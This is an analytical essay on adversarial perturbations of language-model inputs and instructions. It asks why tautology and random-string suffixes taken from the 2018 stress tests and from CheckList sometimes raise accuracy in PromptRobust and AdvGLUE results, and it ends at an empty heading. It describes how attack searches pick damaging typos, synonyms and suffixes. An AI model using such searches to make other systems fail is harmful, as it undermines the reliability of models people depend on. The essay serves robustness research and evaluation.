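# Why some adversarial perturbations raise model accuracy

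## Behavioural tests, stress tests and adversarial attacks

An adversarial perturbation is a change someone makes to a machine-learning model's input to cause an error. In text, the change may be a typo, a synonym or an extra sentence. It should not change the correct answer. Most such changes lower a model's accuracy, but some raise it. The clearest cases involve strings that are irrelevant to the task. Researchers attacked large language models by appending strings such as "and true is true" to their instructions, and in some settings the models then gave more correct answers.

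These attack strings were originally diagnostic tests. They come from two collections, from 2018 and 2020, whose designers wanted to learn which abilities language models lacked. A test and an attack can use the same string but have different criteria for failure, so this history affects what a rise in accuracy means.

### How attacks work and how researchers score them

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) give an example in *TextAttack*, a paper on their open-source toolkit of the same name. A sentiment classifier, which sorts reviews into positive and negative, rated "Perfect performance by the actor" positive with 99% confidence, but rated it negative with 100% confidence after "Spotless" replaced "Perfect".

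The attack found that synonym by search. Morris and colleagues break every attack on text into four parts. A transformation generates candidate changes, for instance by swapping words for their neighbours in a thesaurus. Constraints throw out candidates that stray too far from the original in meaning or grammar. A goal function decides whether the model's output counts as a success for the attacker, and a search method queries the model again and again and keeps the most promising candidates. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *PromptRobust*, write the same idea as an optimisation problem. For an input x with correct answer y, the attacker looks for

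max over δ in C of L[f(x + δ), y]

where δ is the perturbation, C is the set of perturbations the rules allow, f is the model, and L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's output moves away from the correct answer. The word perturbation on its own covers any change that should leave the correct answer alone, whatever the motive. An adversarial attack picks the perturbation so as to make the model answer wrongly.

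Clean accuracy is the share of items that the model answers correctly before the perturbation, and perturbed accuracy is the share afterwards. Attack success rate is usually the share of originally correct items that the attack turns wrong. TextAttack's documentation page *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?* gives an example with 200 film reviews. The classifier got 157 right, a clean accuracy of 78.5%. An attack that alters individual letters turned 128 of those 157 wrong, a success rate of 81.5%. That left 29 of the 200 reviews correctly classified, a perturbed accuracy of 14.5%.

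The toolkit skips any item the model already gets wrong, so it left out the other 43 reviews. Changing a few letters might well have corrected some of them, but the figures would not show it, because accuracy after an attack cannot exceed clean accuracy under this scoring method. Detecting an increase requires perturbing and scoring every item, as in the 2018 tests.

### Natural language inference and the 2018 stress tests

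Those tests make sense only in relation to the task their designers wrote them for. In natural language inference, a model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and labels the pair entailment if the hypothesis is true given the premise, contradiction if it is false, and neutral if the premise does not settle it. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives three examples with the same premise, a person on a horse jumping over a broken-down airplane. It labels the hypothesis that the person is outdoors, on a horse, as entailment, the hypothesis that the person is at a diner ordering an omelette as contradiction, and the hypothesis that the person is training the horse for a competition as neutral.

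Samuel Bowman and colleagues released the first very large collection of such pairs, more than 500,000, with *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (2015). MultiNLI, a successor that draws on several genres of text, followed in 2017. For both, crowdworkers received a premise and wrote a sentence for each of the three labels. By 2018 the better systems scored above 70% on MultiNLI. In *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018) asked how much of that performance came from inference and how much from matching patterns in the crowdworkers' writing.

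"Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference" samples 100 wrong answers from one of the strongest systems of the time, sorts them by likely cause, and builds automatic tests for the causes that can be reproduced at scale. Two of the six tests measure competence with antonyms and arithmetic, and one adds spelling errors. The other three are distraction tests that append a tautology, a statement that is always true.

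| Test | Text appended | Sentence it goes on | Weakness it should expose | Share of sampled errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | "and true is true" | Hypothesis | Predicting entailment when the two sentences share many words, and neutral when they share few | 29% |
| Negation | "and false is not true" | Hypothesis | Predicting contradiction because a word such as "not" is present | 13% |
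| Length mismatch | "and true is true", five times | Premise | Losing the thread when the premise is much longer than the hypothesis | 3% |

In the word-overlap test, for example, the hypothesis "The country's history has been turbulent" becomes "The country's history has been turbulent and true is true". The correct label stays the same because adding a tautology T to a hypothesis h doesn't change when it is true. A premise that entails h, rules it out or leaves it open therefore does the same to "h and T". The same holds when the tautology is added to the premise. Because the sentences read oddly, Naik and colleagues also had human annotators label them. Their labels matched the original ones for 91% of the word-overlap items and 85% of the length items, which is close to the agreement on ordinary MultiNLI pairs.

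Every item in the development set got the same tautology, which was not chosen to suit any model or item. The score was accuracy over the whole set, including items that a model had originally got wrong, so a tautology that corrected enough of those items would have raised the score. All six systems nevertheless lost accuracy on every test. The system whose errors had inspired the tests fell from 74.2% to 39.5% on the negation test.

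Training with a fixed string also has a narrow effect. When Naik and colleagues added the negation tautology to the training data of a simple baseline model, its accuracy on the negation test rose from 51.4% to 68.9%. The retrained model scored only 49.0% when the test used "green is not red" as the tautology instead, because it had learned to disregard one particular phrase.

### CheckList

Two years later, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues proposed a more general method, CheckList, in *Beyond Accuracy* (2020). It is based on behavioural testing in software engineering, which checks what a program does with given inputs without looking at its code. The tester draws up a grid whose rows are abilities a language model should have, such as handling negation, names or the order of events, and whose columns are three types of test. The paper's running example is Google's commercial sentiment service.

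A minimum functionality test is a small set of simple examples with known answers, used to test one behaviour. Ribeiro and colleagues filled in a template to produce sentences like "I didn't love the food", which a sentiment model should label negative. Google's service failed on 76.4% of them.

An invariance test changes an input in a way that should not affect the model's prediction, then checks whether the prediction stays the same. For example, one test replaces "Cuba" with "Canada" in a tweet to an airline about wanting to fly to Cuba. Such swaps changed the tested service's prediction in 20.8% of cases. To exclude trivial changes, Ribeiro and colleagues counted a failure only if the predicted label changed and the model's probability moved by more than 0.1.

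A directional expectation test changes an input in a way that should affect the model's output in a known direction. For example, adding "You are lame." to a tweet should not make its sentiment score more positive. But adding negative phrases like this one raised the score by more than 0.1 in 34.6% of cases.

The string that later circulated as the "CheckList attack" comes from a single invariance test in this large collection. The test adds a randomly generated web link or Twitter handle, such as "@pi9QDK", to a tweet. This changed between 7.4% and 24.8% of predictions, depending on the model. Ribeiro and colleagues describe these additions as "random (not adversarial)" and say that CheckList cannot directly address worst-case security problems. They intended it for finding bugs. In a session of about five hours, the Microsoft team behind another commercial sentiment model used the method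 to devise roughly 30 tests and found many faults that its existing checks had missed.

### Where a test and an attack part ways

In an adversarial attack, the attacker tries candidate changes against the model and keeps the one that does the most damage, so the result depends on the size of the allowed set and on how many queries the attacker can make. In a behavioural test, the designer fixes the change in advance or draws it at random, without searching for the most harmful one. A random string has no built-in tendency to lower accuracy, so it can turn a wrong answer into the right one as well as the reverse.

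They also differ in their need for correct answers. The attacker needs y because the loss compares the model's output with it. Minimum functionality tests need labels too, as did the 2018 stress tests. Invariance and directional tests need no labels because they compare two of the model's outputs with each other, and Ribeiro and colleagues ran theirs on unlabelled airline tweets. The idea comes from metamorphic testing, a technique for programs whose correct output is hard to know. *Test It Before You Trust It* (Racharak, Ragkhitwetsagul and colleagues, 2025) explains it with a search engine. Nobody knows the right number of hits for "software", but a search for it should return more than a search for "software testing".

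A model fails an invariance test if its answer changes at all, but it fails under an adversarial attack only if a right answer becomes wrong.

Suppose a classifier labels 70 of 100 reviews correctly, and someone then appends a random string to each review. Twelve wrong answers become right and five right answers become wrong, so accuracy rises to 77%. The attack success rate is 5 out of 70, about 7%. Seventeen of the 100 answers changed, so the invariance test has a failure rate of 17% if each change clears the probability threshold. Accuracy can therefore rise even when the model fails the invariance test on many reviews. With three labels, as in natural language inference, a model can also switch from one wrong label to another, which adds invariance failures without changing accuracy. Conversely, a classifier that called every review positive would be useless but would pass every invariance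 test.

### How the tests became attacks

The distinction between stress tests and adversarial evaluation was never very clear. Naik and colleagues called their stress-test items adversarial examples, and were inspired by an earlier evaluation that appended distracting sentences to reading-comprehension passages. The survey *Beyond Leaderboards* (2020) nonetheless lists stress tests separately from adversarial evaluation, which it defines by the aim of fooling a target model.

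Toolkits then made this conversion of tests into attacks explicit. TextAttack includes a ready-made attack "recipe" named after CheckList. It combines several changes from the invariance tests (swapping names, numbers and places, and expanding or forming contractions) with a greedy search for a wrong classification. Its programmers labelled it an implementation of "the attack used in" the CheckList paper, though Ribeiro and colleagues describe no such search. The swap of "Cuba" for "Canada" is now one of many candidates, from which the search selects those that push the model towards an error.

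*Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) uses 14 attack methods to build an adversarial version of GLUE, a standard set of language-understanding tasks. Its "distraction-based" perturbations include the tautologies, labelled StressTest, and the random links and handles, labelled CheckList. Other parts of the same two test collections appear in the benchmark as human-written examples, so each name covers two quite different things. The benchmark leaves distractions out of the task that asks whether two questions mean the same, because an added string might change the correct answer there.

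They also add all three tautologies to the hypothesis, which undoes the original design of the fivefold "and true is true". Naik and colleagues had added it to the premise because they blamed unwieldy premises for the errors. Adding the same twenty words to the hypothesis narrows the difference in length between the two, or reverses it. Later users have kept the names but lost more of the context. The documentation of aiXamine, a platform for evaluating language models, lists both as attacks on a film-review sentiment task and describes StressTest as adding true statements to the end of the hypothesis, although a film review has no hypothesis.

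Zhu and colleagues moved the strings again, from the individual item to the instruction that precedes every item in a dataset. For StressTest, they append one of the three tautologies to that instruction, and for CheckList, a random string of ten letters and digits. Neither suffix changes the premise or the hypothesis, so the tautologies no longer affect the overlap or the sentence lengths that Naik and colleagues had set out to disturb.

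## PromptRobust: test-suite suffixes that sometimes helped

Zhu and colleagues ran a large early test of these suffixes on language models. They released their benchmark in 2023 as PromptBench, later renamed it PromptRobust, and kept the old name for a wider library of evaluation tools. They mainly concluded that language models perform poorly when their instructions are changed. They also noticed that the StressTest suffix "paradoxically bolsters" performance on some datasets, and proposed an explanation. The models they tested are now old, and the project's public ranking, PromptBench's *Adversarial Prompt Leaderboard*, stops at GPT-4. But the project also published many of its results for individual prompts, so readers can see where some of the average gains came from.

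### Attacking the instruction

An input in PromptRobust consists of an instruction P, such as a request to classify a review as positive or negative, and an item x, the review itself. Since all items in a dataset share the perturbed instruction, the attacker adds up the loss over all of them and looks for

max over δ in C of Σ L[f([P + δ, x]), y]

where [P + δ, x] is the perturbed instruction followed by the item. A single bad perturbation can spoil hundreds of answers at once, and a lucky one can improve hundreds.

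Zhu and colleagues describe their seven attacks as simulating mistakes that ordinary users make. Two of them, TextBugger and DeepWordBug, introduce typos. TextFooler and BertAttack swap words for near-synonyms. A "semantic" attack rewords the instruction by translating it into English from six other languages. The other two attacks add suffixes, drawn from the three tautologies in StressTest and from 50 random strings in CheckList.

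By the formula above, an attack should keep the most damaging candidate, and the published results suggest that it did. In *t5_fewshot*, a log of results for Google's model Flan-T5-large, four of the six instructions attacked on a grammar dataset ended up with the same string out of the 50, "zexKUTWJYG", which would almost never happen if the strings were drawn at random. The attack therefore chose its string through a small search, instead of using a random one as the original CheckList test did.

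Five human judges checked whether the perturbed instructions still meant the same as the originals, but they did not check the suffixes, because a suffix leaves the original wording intact. Intact wording does not fully guarantee the same meaning, though. Most of the instructions end with the list of permitted answers, and the suffix comes straight after it, so a model reads "Respond with 'Acceptable' or 'Unacceptable' and false is not true" followed by a colon. The model might well take the extra words as part of the answer it should give. An instruction is neither true nor false, so it is not covered by the argument Naik and colleagues could make, that a tautology never changes whether a hypothesis is true.

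For each dataset, Zhu and colleagues wrote ten instructions that describe the task and ten that give the model a role, such as a grammar checker. They used each instruction alone (zero-shot) and with three solved examples (few-shot), which makes 40 prompts per dataset and model. They attacked the three prompts with the highest clean accuracy from each of these four kinds, 12 in total. The 13 datasets cover sentiment, grammar, paraphrase, inference, general knowledge, reading comprehension, translation and mathematics.

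Three of the nine models in the study could hardly do the tasks even with clean prompts. Dolly-6B, for example, scored 0.53% on a set of duplicate questions. That left six to attack: Flan-T5-large, Flan-UL2, Vicuna-13B, Llama-2-13B-chat, ChatGPT and GPT-4. Searching for prompts against GPT-4 would have cost too much, so it received the ones that the attacks had found for ChatGPT. The other five models account for the study's headline figure of 4,788 adversarial prompts. Twelve prompts, 13 datasets, seven attacks and five models make 5,460, less 672 for four datasets on which Vicuna and Llama 2 produced meaningless output. (The sum printed in the paper contains a stray factor of three and would come to 3,444.)

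### The main results

Accuracy before the attack differed widely between models, so Zhu and colleagues report relative losses. Their performance drop rate, or PDR, is

PDR = 1 − Σ M[f([A(P), x]), y] / Σ M[f([P, x]), y]

where A(P) is the attacked instruction and M is the score for one item. In classification M is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. For reading comprehension and translation it is a measure of overlap with a reference answer. A PDR of 0.25 means that the model lost a quarter of its clean score, and a negative PDR means that the attack helped.

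The table gives the average PDR of both suffixes and of BertAttack, the most damaging method, with standard deviations.

| Model | CheckList | StressTest | BertAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-large | 0.04 ± 0.08 | 0.18 ± 0.24 | 0.21 ± 0.24 |
| Flan-UL2 | 0.04 ± 0.07 | 0.06 ± 0.09 | 0.16 ± 0.22 |
| Vicuna-13B | 0.64 ± 0.27 | 0.29 ± 0.40 | 0.84 ± 0.23 |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 0.34 ± 0.33 | 0.20 ± 0.30 | 0.74 ± 0.33 |
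| ChatGPT | 0.07 ± 0.13 | 0.06 ± 0.12 | 0.34 ± 0.34 |
| GPT-4 | −0.02 ± 0.09 | 0.03 ± 0.15 | 0.27 ± 0.40 |
| Overall | 0.12 ± 0.23 | 0.11 ± 0.23 | 0.33 ± 0.34 |

On average, both suffixes hurt performance, about a third as much as BertAttack did. Which suffix did more harm depended on the model. The tautologies hurt Flan-T5-large more than four times as much as the random strings did, while the random strings hurt Vicuna twice as much as the tautologies did. The overall figures are also somewhat uncertain, because a plain mean over the 13 datasets gives 0.16 for CheckList and 0.14 for StressTest, both higher than the reported values, and the paper states no weighting that would explain the difference.

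The suffixes' standard deviations are about twice their overall means, but that spread could arise even if no attack had helped. If four out of five attacks had no effect and the fifth cut the model's score by 57%, the mean drop would be 0.11 and the standard deviation 0.23, exactly as for StressTest.

StressTest lowers average performance on all 13 datasets, with the smallest drops being 0.02 for reading comprehension and 0.03 for general knowledge. Zhu and colleagues write that it improves performance on some datasets, so the gains they had in mind must have occurred with particular models or prompts and been hidden by the averaging.

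Only three averages in the main tables are negative, all for GPT-4. One is the −0.02 under CheckList. The other two are averages over all seven attacks, −0.03 ± 0.02 on MultiNLI, the inference dataset behind the 2018 stress tests, and −0.02 ± 0.01 on a set of United Nations translations. In both of these, the spread is smaller than the mean, so the improvement looks consistent, but it is tiny. GPT-4 answered only 200 MultiNLI items, so at a clean accuracy of around 80%, a PDR of −0.03 amounts to about five more correct answers. Every attack on a given instruction is also compared with the same clean score, so a few chance errors in the clean run would make all seven attacks look slightly helpful.

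Another reason GPT-4's results are weak evidence about the suffixes is that GPT-4 was tested on the strings that had lowered ChatGPT's performance the most. Those strings were more or less arbitrary for GPT-4, so one would expect an average effect near zero.

### How PDR exaggerates gains

PDR reaches its maximum of 1 when an attack reduces the score to zero, but its minimum depends on the clean score. With clean accuracy c, a perturbation that made every answer correct would have a PDR of 1 − 1/c. That is −0.25 for a model that starts at 80%, and −19 for one that starts at 5%.

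So the PDR for a given gain in accuracy depends on the starting accuracy. A seven-point rise gives a PDR of about −0.09 when accuracy goes from 80% to 87%, but −1.4 when it goes from 5% to 12%.

Averaging makes this worse, because one large negative value can outweigh several complete failures. Suppose a model scores 60% with one prompt and 5% with another, and an attack cuts the first to zero and raises the second to 15%. The two PDRs are 1 and −2. Their average is −0.5, which suggests a 50% improvement, even though the model's average accuracy has fallen from 32.5% to 7.5%.

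The largest gains in the study have this problem. Zhu and colleagues took the prompts that had hurt one model most and tried them on other models. BertAttack prompts found for Flan-T5-large had an average PDR of −1.39 on Vicuna, with a standard deviation of 5.67. Taken literally, Vicuna's scores after the attack averaged 2.39 times its clean scores. BertAttack prompts found for UL2 had a PDR of −0.70 ± 3.18 on Vicuna. Zhu and colleagues call this an "unanticipated enhancement" and treat it as a sign of how complex robustness is.

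In the transfer results, averages fall below −0.13 only when Vicuna is the target. With ChatGPT, Flan-T5-large or UL2 as the target, all averages lie between −0.13 and 0.18. The suffixes had no large effect even on Vicuna. Transferred CheckList strings averaged between −0.13 and 0.19, and transferred tautologies between 0.01 and 0.06.

Vicuna stands out because its clean scores were low. It averaged 12.9% on MultiNLI, where random guessing among the three labels would score 33%. Its average was below chance on eight of the nine datasets on which Zhu and colleagues attacked it.

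The transfer procedure then selected some of Vicuna's worst prompts. The log *vicuna_fewshot* records Vicuna's results, with solved examples in the prompt, on CoLA, a dataset of sentences that a model should label as acceptable or unacceptable English. Across 20 wordings of the instruction, Vicuna's clean accuracy ranged from 0.1% to 65.2%, while Flan-T5-large's ranged only from 74.5% to 78.1%. The attacks perturbed Flan-T5-large's three best task descriptions, and with the same three wordings Vicuna scored 1.1%, 1.6% and 5.3%.

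If a perturbation raised Vicuna's accuracy from 1.1% to 11%, still a poor score, the PDR would be −9. Nine other prompts would have to drop to zero accuracy to bring the average PDR back to zero. A handful of such cases is enough to explain an average of −1.39 and a standard deviation four times as large. When Zhu and colleagues attacked Vicuna directly, starting from its own best prompts, it lost 69% of its score on average.

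### Gains in the individual results

PromptBench's *adv_prompts* folder holds eight of the project's logs, one zero-shot and one few-shot for each of ChatGPT, Flan-T5-large, UL2 and Vicuna. Each entry gives the original instruction, the attacked one, both accuracies and the "dropped acc", the difference between the accuracies in percentage points. These are plain accuracies, so they avoid the distortions of PDR.

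The clearest gains from a suffix are in the MultiNLI results in *vicuna_zeroshot*, where StressTest raised Vicuna's accuracy on all six attacked instructions, while CheckList lowered it on the same six.

| Instruction begins | Tautology appended | Clean accuracy | With StressTest suffix | With CheckList suffix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Assess the connection" | "and true is true", five times | 22.5% | 24.8% | 15.4% |
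| "Please classify the relationship" | "and false is not true" | 21.6% | 28.3% | 12.3% |
| "Indicate if the connection" | "and false is not true" | 19.3% | 26.4% | 14.8% |
| "Functioning as an entailment evaluation tool" | "and false is not true" | 29.2% | 30.8% | 15.0% |
| "As an entailment identification system" | "and true is true", five times | 28.4% | 33.1% | 13.4% |
| "Working as an entailment classifier" | "and true is true", five times | 25.0% | 29.5% | 7.9% |

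The gains average 4.5 points, or a PDR of about −0.20. They are too large to be variation between runs. The log contains a second clean run for each of these instructions, from the DeepWordBug attack, and the two clean runs never differ by more than 0.1 points, or one item in 1,000. If the attack kept the most harmful of its three tautologies, as it should have, all three raised accuracy on all six instructions.

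A negative result of this kind is possible only because the suffix attacks always append something. StressTest must use one of its three candidates, even if all three raise accuracy. DeepWordBug can return the original prompt unchanged, as it did for one of the CoLA instructions, so it doesn't have to return a prompt that raises accuracy.

The suffix improved Vicuna's accuracy somewhat, but all six accuracies are below a third, which is roughly what the model would have scored by giving the same label every time.

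On MRPC, a set of 408 sentence pairs that a model should label "equivalent" or "not_equivalent", StressTest raised Vicuna's accuracy on two of six instructions, from 67.16% to 67.89% on one and from 56.86% to 58.09% on the other. These gains amount to three and five pairs, while clean accuracy on a single instruction varied by up to two pairs between runs. Accuracy on the other four instructions fell by 1.2 to 18.9 points. On CoLA, accuracy fell on all six, although on one it fell only from 62.3% to 62.1%. When the prompt included solved examples, the tautologies lowered Vicuna's accuracy on CoLA by 30.8 to 46.6 points.

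So the same three tautologies helped Vicuna slightly on one dataset, had almost no effect or did moderate harm on another, and did severe harm on a third. Flan-T5-large, which performed much better than Vicuna on all three datasets, lost only 0.1 to 2.3 points on CoLA with either suffix.

Some of the differences printed in the logs are wrong. For the CoLA instruction that DeepWordBug left unchanged, the log lists an accuracy of 62.20% both before and after the attack, but a drop of 7.00%. Elsewhere the printed drop is sometimes off by 0.01, which looks like rounding. Anyone collecting gains and losses from these files should recompute them from the two accuracies.

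### Wrong answers or unreadable ones

Vicuna's 12.9% accuracy on a three-way choice is far below the roughly 33% expected from naming labels at random. Misunderstanding the sentences is unlikely to explain a score that low. More likely, Vicuna often gave no recognisable label.

The benchmark's scoring does not separate these cases. The example code on the *Prompt Attack* page of PromptBench's documentation converts the model's output to a label number and assigns −1 to any output not on the list of labels. Since −1 never matches the correct answer, a rambling but sensible reply counts as an error. Zhu and colleagues found that some attacked prompts led to incoherent replies. For instance, after a DeepWordBug attack on a sentiment task, one model answered "None of the above choices".

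This can matter a lot on MRPC, where about 68% of the pairs are labelled "equivalent". A model that always gave this answer would score about 68%, and one that always answered "not_equivalent" would score about 32%. A model that chose between the two without regard to the sentences would score somewhere in between.

In the project's results for Flan-T5-large, adding "and true is true" five times to one MRPC instruction cut accuracy from 82.60% to 67.89%, or 277 of 408 pairs correct. Answering "equivalent" every time would give almost exactly the same score. On another instruction, the same suffix cut accuracy from 83.09% to 24.51%, well below the score for always giving either one of the two labels. To score that low with readable labels, the model would have had to distinguish the pairs but systematically swap their labels. Unreadable answers are a simpler explanation, though the accuracies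 alone cannot prove it.

The case is stronger for Vicuna. A CheckList suffix reduced one of its MRPC scores from 53.43% to 0.25%, a single correct pair out of 408, and several word-level and character-level attacks reduced its scores to exactly zero. Vicuna must have either stopped producing the two words that the scoring code accepts or reversed its judgement on nearly every pair. These scores therefore don't show that it lost the ability to compare sentences.

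Gains can arise in the same way. Suppose Vicuna was guessing on MultiNLI whenever it named a label. It would score about 21.6% if 65% of its answers contained a readable label, and about 28.3% if 85% did. These match its accuracies before and after "and false is not true" was added to the second instruction in the table. The suffix could therefore have caused the whole rise just by making Vicuna use the permitted words more often. It may also have changed which labels Vicuna chose. Telling these explanations apart would require the raw answers, but the log entries contain only accuracies.

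The comparison of prompt types fits the idea that answer format plays a part. Averaged over all attacks, zero-shot prompts lost about a third of their score and few-shot prompts about a fifth. The three solved examples in a few-shot prompt show the model what an answer should look like, so it may depend less on the wording of the instruction. But they also show it how to do the task, and Vicuna still scored only around 1% on CoLA with clean few-shot prompts.

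### The attention explanation

Zhu and colleagues think instead that a suffix sometimes makes the model attend more to the words that matter. Their example is an inference item in which the words "minnow" and "duck" are important. The model got it wrong with the clean instruction. When "and true is true" was appended, the model attended more to the label "not_entailment", still attended to "minnow" and "duck", and answered correctly.

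"Attention" here does not refer to the attention weights inside a transformer, the architecture of these models. It is a score that Zhu and colleagues compute from gradients. For each word w they take the gradient g of the loss with respect to the word's tokens, the pieces into which the model divides text, and measure its length. Then they rescale the result within the input:

score(w) = (‖g(w)‖ − min) / (max − min)

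where min and max are the smallest and largest lengths for any word in that input. The word with the largest gradient always scores 1 and the word with the smallest scores 0. As a check, they also delete each word in turn and record the absolute change in the loss, which they report gives similar results.

Both measures discard the sign, so a high score shows that the loss is sensitive to a word, but not whether the word pushes the model towards the right answer or away from it. More "attention" to "not_entailment" could therefore accompany a better answer or a worse one.

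The rescaling also complicates comparing an input with and without a suffix. Suppose the gradients in an input range from 0 to 10 and the gradient for "duck" is 2, so "duck" scores 0.2. If the suffix lowers the largest gradient to 4 and the gradient for "duck" stays at 2, the word's score rises to 0.5. In a picture that shades words by score, the model would seem to have focused on "duck", although the only change was that another word lost influence.

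Zhu and colleagues illustrate the gains only with items that the suffix corrected. They attribute these corrections to sharper focus, and the errors that suffixes cause to distraction. For instance, the random string "LKF0FZxMZ4" drew attention away from the word "good" in a review, and the model misjudged the sentiment. This account fits any outcome unless the scores can be used to predict beforehand whether a given suffix will sharpen the model's focus or distract it.

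Even if the suffix does draw the model towards "not_entailment", accuracy might not rise. The model would get more items with that label right and more "entailment" items wrong, so the net effect would depend on how many of each the dataset contains. The example also does not apply directly to the six gains on MultiNLI, where the permitted answers are "entailment", "neutral" and "contradiction". The method cannot be used to examine GPT-4's small gains, because computing gradients requires a model's weights, which OpenAI has not released.

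A proper test of what changed the answers would require an intervention. One could block the suffix's influence on the label words inside an open model and see whether the corrected answers turn wrong again, or replace the tautology with other strings of the same length that shift the attention scores by different amounts. Zhu and colleagues did neither. They report attention scores for a few inputs on which the answer changed, which isn't enough to establish the cause.

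## Answers gained, answers lost, and the effect of search and selection

A suffix can correct some answers and spoil others in the same run. Accuracy rises if it corrects more than it spoils, which depends partly on how many answers were wrong to begin with. The result also depends on how researchers chose the suffix, the prompts and the test items, since those choices can create an apparent gain or hide a real one.

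### The break-even point

Take a model with clean accuracy a on N items. It gets aN of them right and (1 − a)N wrong. Let g be the share of the wrong answers that a perturbation turns right, and l the share of the right answers that it turns wrong. The model then gains (1 − a)gN correct answers and loses alN. Dividing by N gives

change in accuracy = (1 − a)·g − a·l

The two terms cancel when a = g/(g + l). For fixed g and l, a perturbation raises a model's accuracy if it starts below this value and lowers it if it starts above.

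If g and l are equal, the break-even point is 50%. A model with 95% clean accuracy has 19 right answers for every wrong one, so g must be more than 19 times l for its accuracy to rise.

Noise alone raises the accuracy of any model that does worse than random guessing. Suppose a perturbation makes a model replace its answer with one of k labels, picked at random, on a share r of the items. A wrong answer then turns right with probability r/k, and a right answer turns wrong with probability r(1 − 1/k). The gains and losses balance when the model's original accuracy is 1/k, which is the accuracy of random guessing.

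On MNLI, which has three labels, Vicuna's accuracy was below the one third expected from random guessing on all six instructions that StressTest improved. The StressTest tautologies could therefore have helped just by making its answers more random. But then any added string would have helped, and the CheckList strings lowered accuracy on the same six instructions.

### GPT-4 on AdvGLUE

A suffix helped GPT-4 most visibly in a side experiment where the model scored far above chance. Zhu and colleagues combined their perturbed instructions with items from Adversarial GLUE (AdvGLUE), which were already perturbed. The table gives GPT-4's accuracy in per cent and lists the attacks from least to most damaging on average. SST-2 contains film reviews, QQP contains pairs of questions that may be duplicates, and the other three are inference tasks. Bold marks a rise over the clean instruction on the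 same AdvGLUE items.

| Instruction | Average | SST-2 | QQP | MNLI | QNLI | RTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, with ordinary items | 81.48 | 96.10 | 78.23 | 81.05 | 64.50 | 87.54 |
| Clean, with AdvGLUE items | 66.91 | 63.51 | 70.51 | 63.64 | 62.84 | 74.07 |
| CheckList | 64.61 | **69.59** | 66.67 | 57.85 | 56.08 | 72.84 |
| DeepWordBug | 64.32 | **66.22** | 61.54 | 59.50 | 61.49 | 72.84 |
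| StressTest | 60.52 | 50.68 | 56.41 | 59.50 | 59.46 | **76.54** |
| TextBugger | 57.79 | 58.78 | 44.87 | 47.93 | 60.81 | **76.54** |
| Semantic | 38.95 | 0.00 | 38.46 | 48.76 | **65.54** | 41.98 |
| BertAttack | 24.64 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 27.27 | 24.32 | 71.60 |
| TextFooler | 10.73 | 2.03 | 1.28 | 46.28 | 4.05 | 0.00 |

Accuracy rose in five of the 35 combinations of attack and task and fell in the other 30. The CheckList suffix raised it by six points on SST-2 but lowered it on the other four tasks, and average accuracy fell from 66.91% to 64.61%. Zhu and colleagues call the gains surprising and leave them for future research.

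The public part of AdvGLUE, the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, contains 148 items for SST-2, 78 for QQP, 121 for MNLI, 148 for QNLI and 81 for RTE. Every AdvGLUE percentage for a single task corresponds to a whole number of that task's items. An average over several prompts would rarely do so, which suggests that each figure comes from a single prompt.

In counts rather than percentages, GPT-4 classified 94 SST-2 reviews correctly without the CheckList suffix and 103 with it. The other four rises were four, four, two and two items. With CheckList, GPT-4 gave three fewer correct answers on QQP, seven fewer on MNLI, ten fewer on QNLI and one fewer on RTE. Including the gain on SST-2, the net loss was 12 correct answers over all 576 items.

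Suppose the suffix had corrected a quarter of the wrong answers on SST-2 and spoiled one in twenty of the right ones, so that g = 0.25 and l = 0.05. From 63.51%, accuracy would change by

0.3649 × 0.25 − 0.6351 × 0.05 = +0.059

or about six points, as it did. From the 96.10% that GPT-4 scored on ordinary reviews, the same rates would give

0.039 × 0.25 − 0.961 × 0.05 = −0.038

or a loss of about four points. The break-even point for these rates is 83%.

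These rates are assumptions, chosen because they roughly reproduce the observed rise. Zhu and colleagues report only accuracies, and a net gain of nine reviews fits many pairs of rates. GPT-4 could have gained nine answers and lost none, or gained all 54 it had got wrong and lost 45 it had got right. The true rates would probably also differ between ordinary reviews and AdvGLUE's. Whatever the rates, a net gain of nine would be impossible at 96.10% accuracy, because a set of 148 reviews would contain only about six errors.

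### Items that earlier models had failed

GPT-4 had so many wrong answers to correct because of how Wang and colleagues built the benchmark. They attacked three language models that predate ChatGPT (BERT, RoBERTa and an ensemble of RoBERTa models). They kept items from the word-level and sentence-structure attacks only if those items fooled all three models, and they dropped word-level items in which the attack had changed more than 15% of the words. Five people then labelled each remaining item, which stayed in the benchmark only if at least four of them chose the original label. On SST-2, the attacks had an average success rate of 63% before this filtering, but only 6% of attempts produced an item that also passed it.

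The three attacked models have zero clean accuracy on the filtered items by construction, so a = 0 and the identity gives a change in accuracy of g. These models have no right answers to lose, so a further perturbation can only leave their accuracy at zero or raise it.

Even retraining a model restores many of the answers. Wang and colleagues retrained BERT from a different random seed and tested it on the finished benchmark. Averaged over tasks, its accuracy on the filtered types of item ranged from 32% to 46%, although the BERT they had attacked failed every one of those items. So many of the failures depended on details of one trained model. Others carried over, since the retrained BERT still did worse than random guessing overall on every task.

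Attacks can be expected to produce such fragile errors. A search usually stops as soon as the answer flips, and the 15% limit excludes heavy edits. Many of the resulting items probably lie just on the wrong side of the boundary between two labels, where another small change could move them back.

This explanation applies to GPT-4 only indirectly, because Wang and colleagues selected items that mislead language models, rather than items that GPT-4 got wrong. Still, GPT-4's error rate on reviews rose from 4% to 36%. If it made many of those errors by a narrow margin, an irrelevant string in the instruction might have corrected them. One could test this by comparing how often a range of neutral changes to the instruction correct GPT-4's errors on AdvGLUE and on ordinary reviews. The table offers little support for the idea, since 30 of the 35 combinations worsened results on these same items.

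Wang and colleagues exempted two kinds of AdvGLUE items from the filter because they considered the labels safe: the human-written examples and the "distraction" items, which contain the tautologies or random links and handles. These exempt items make up about a third of the hidden SST-2 test set, and the public items come from the same procedure. But Wang and colleagues seem to have kept mainly the distraction items that fooled a model, since the retrained BERT got only 24% of them right, which would be surprising otherwise.

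### Whether nine reviews could be chance

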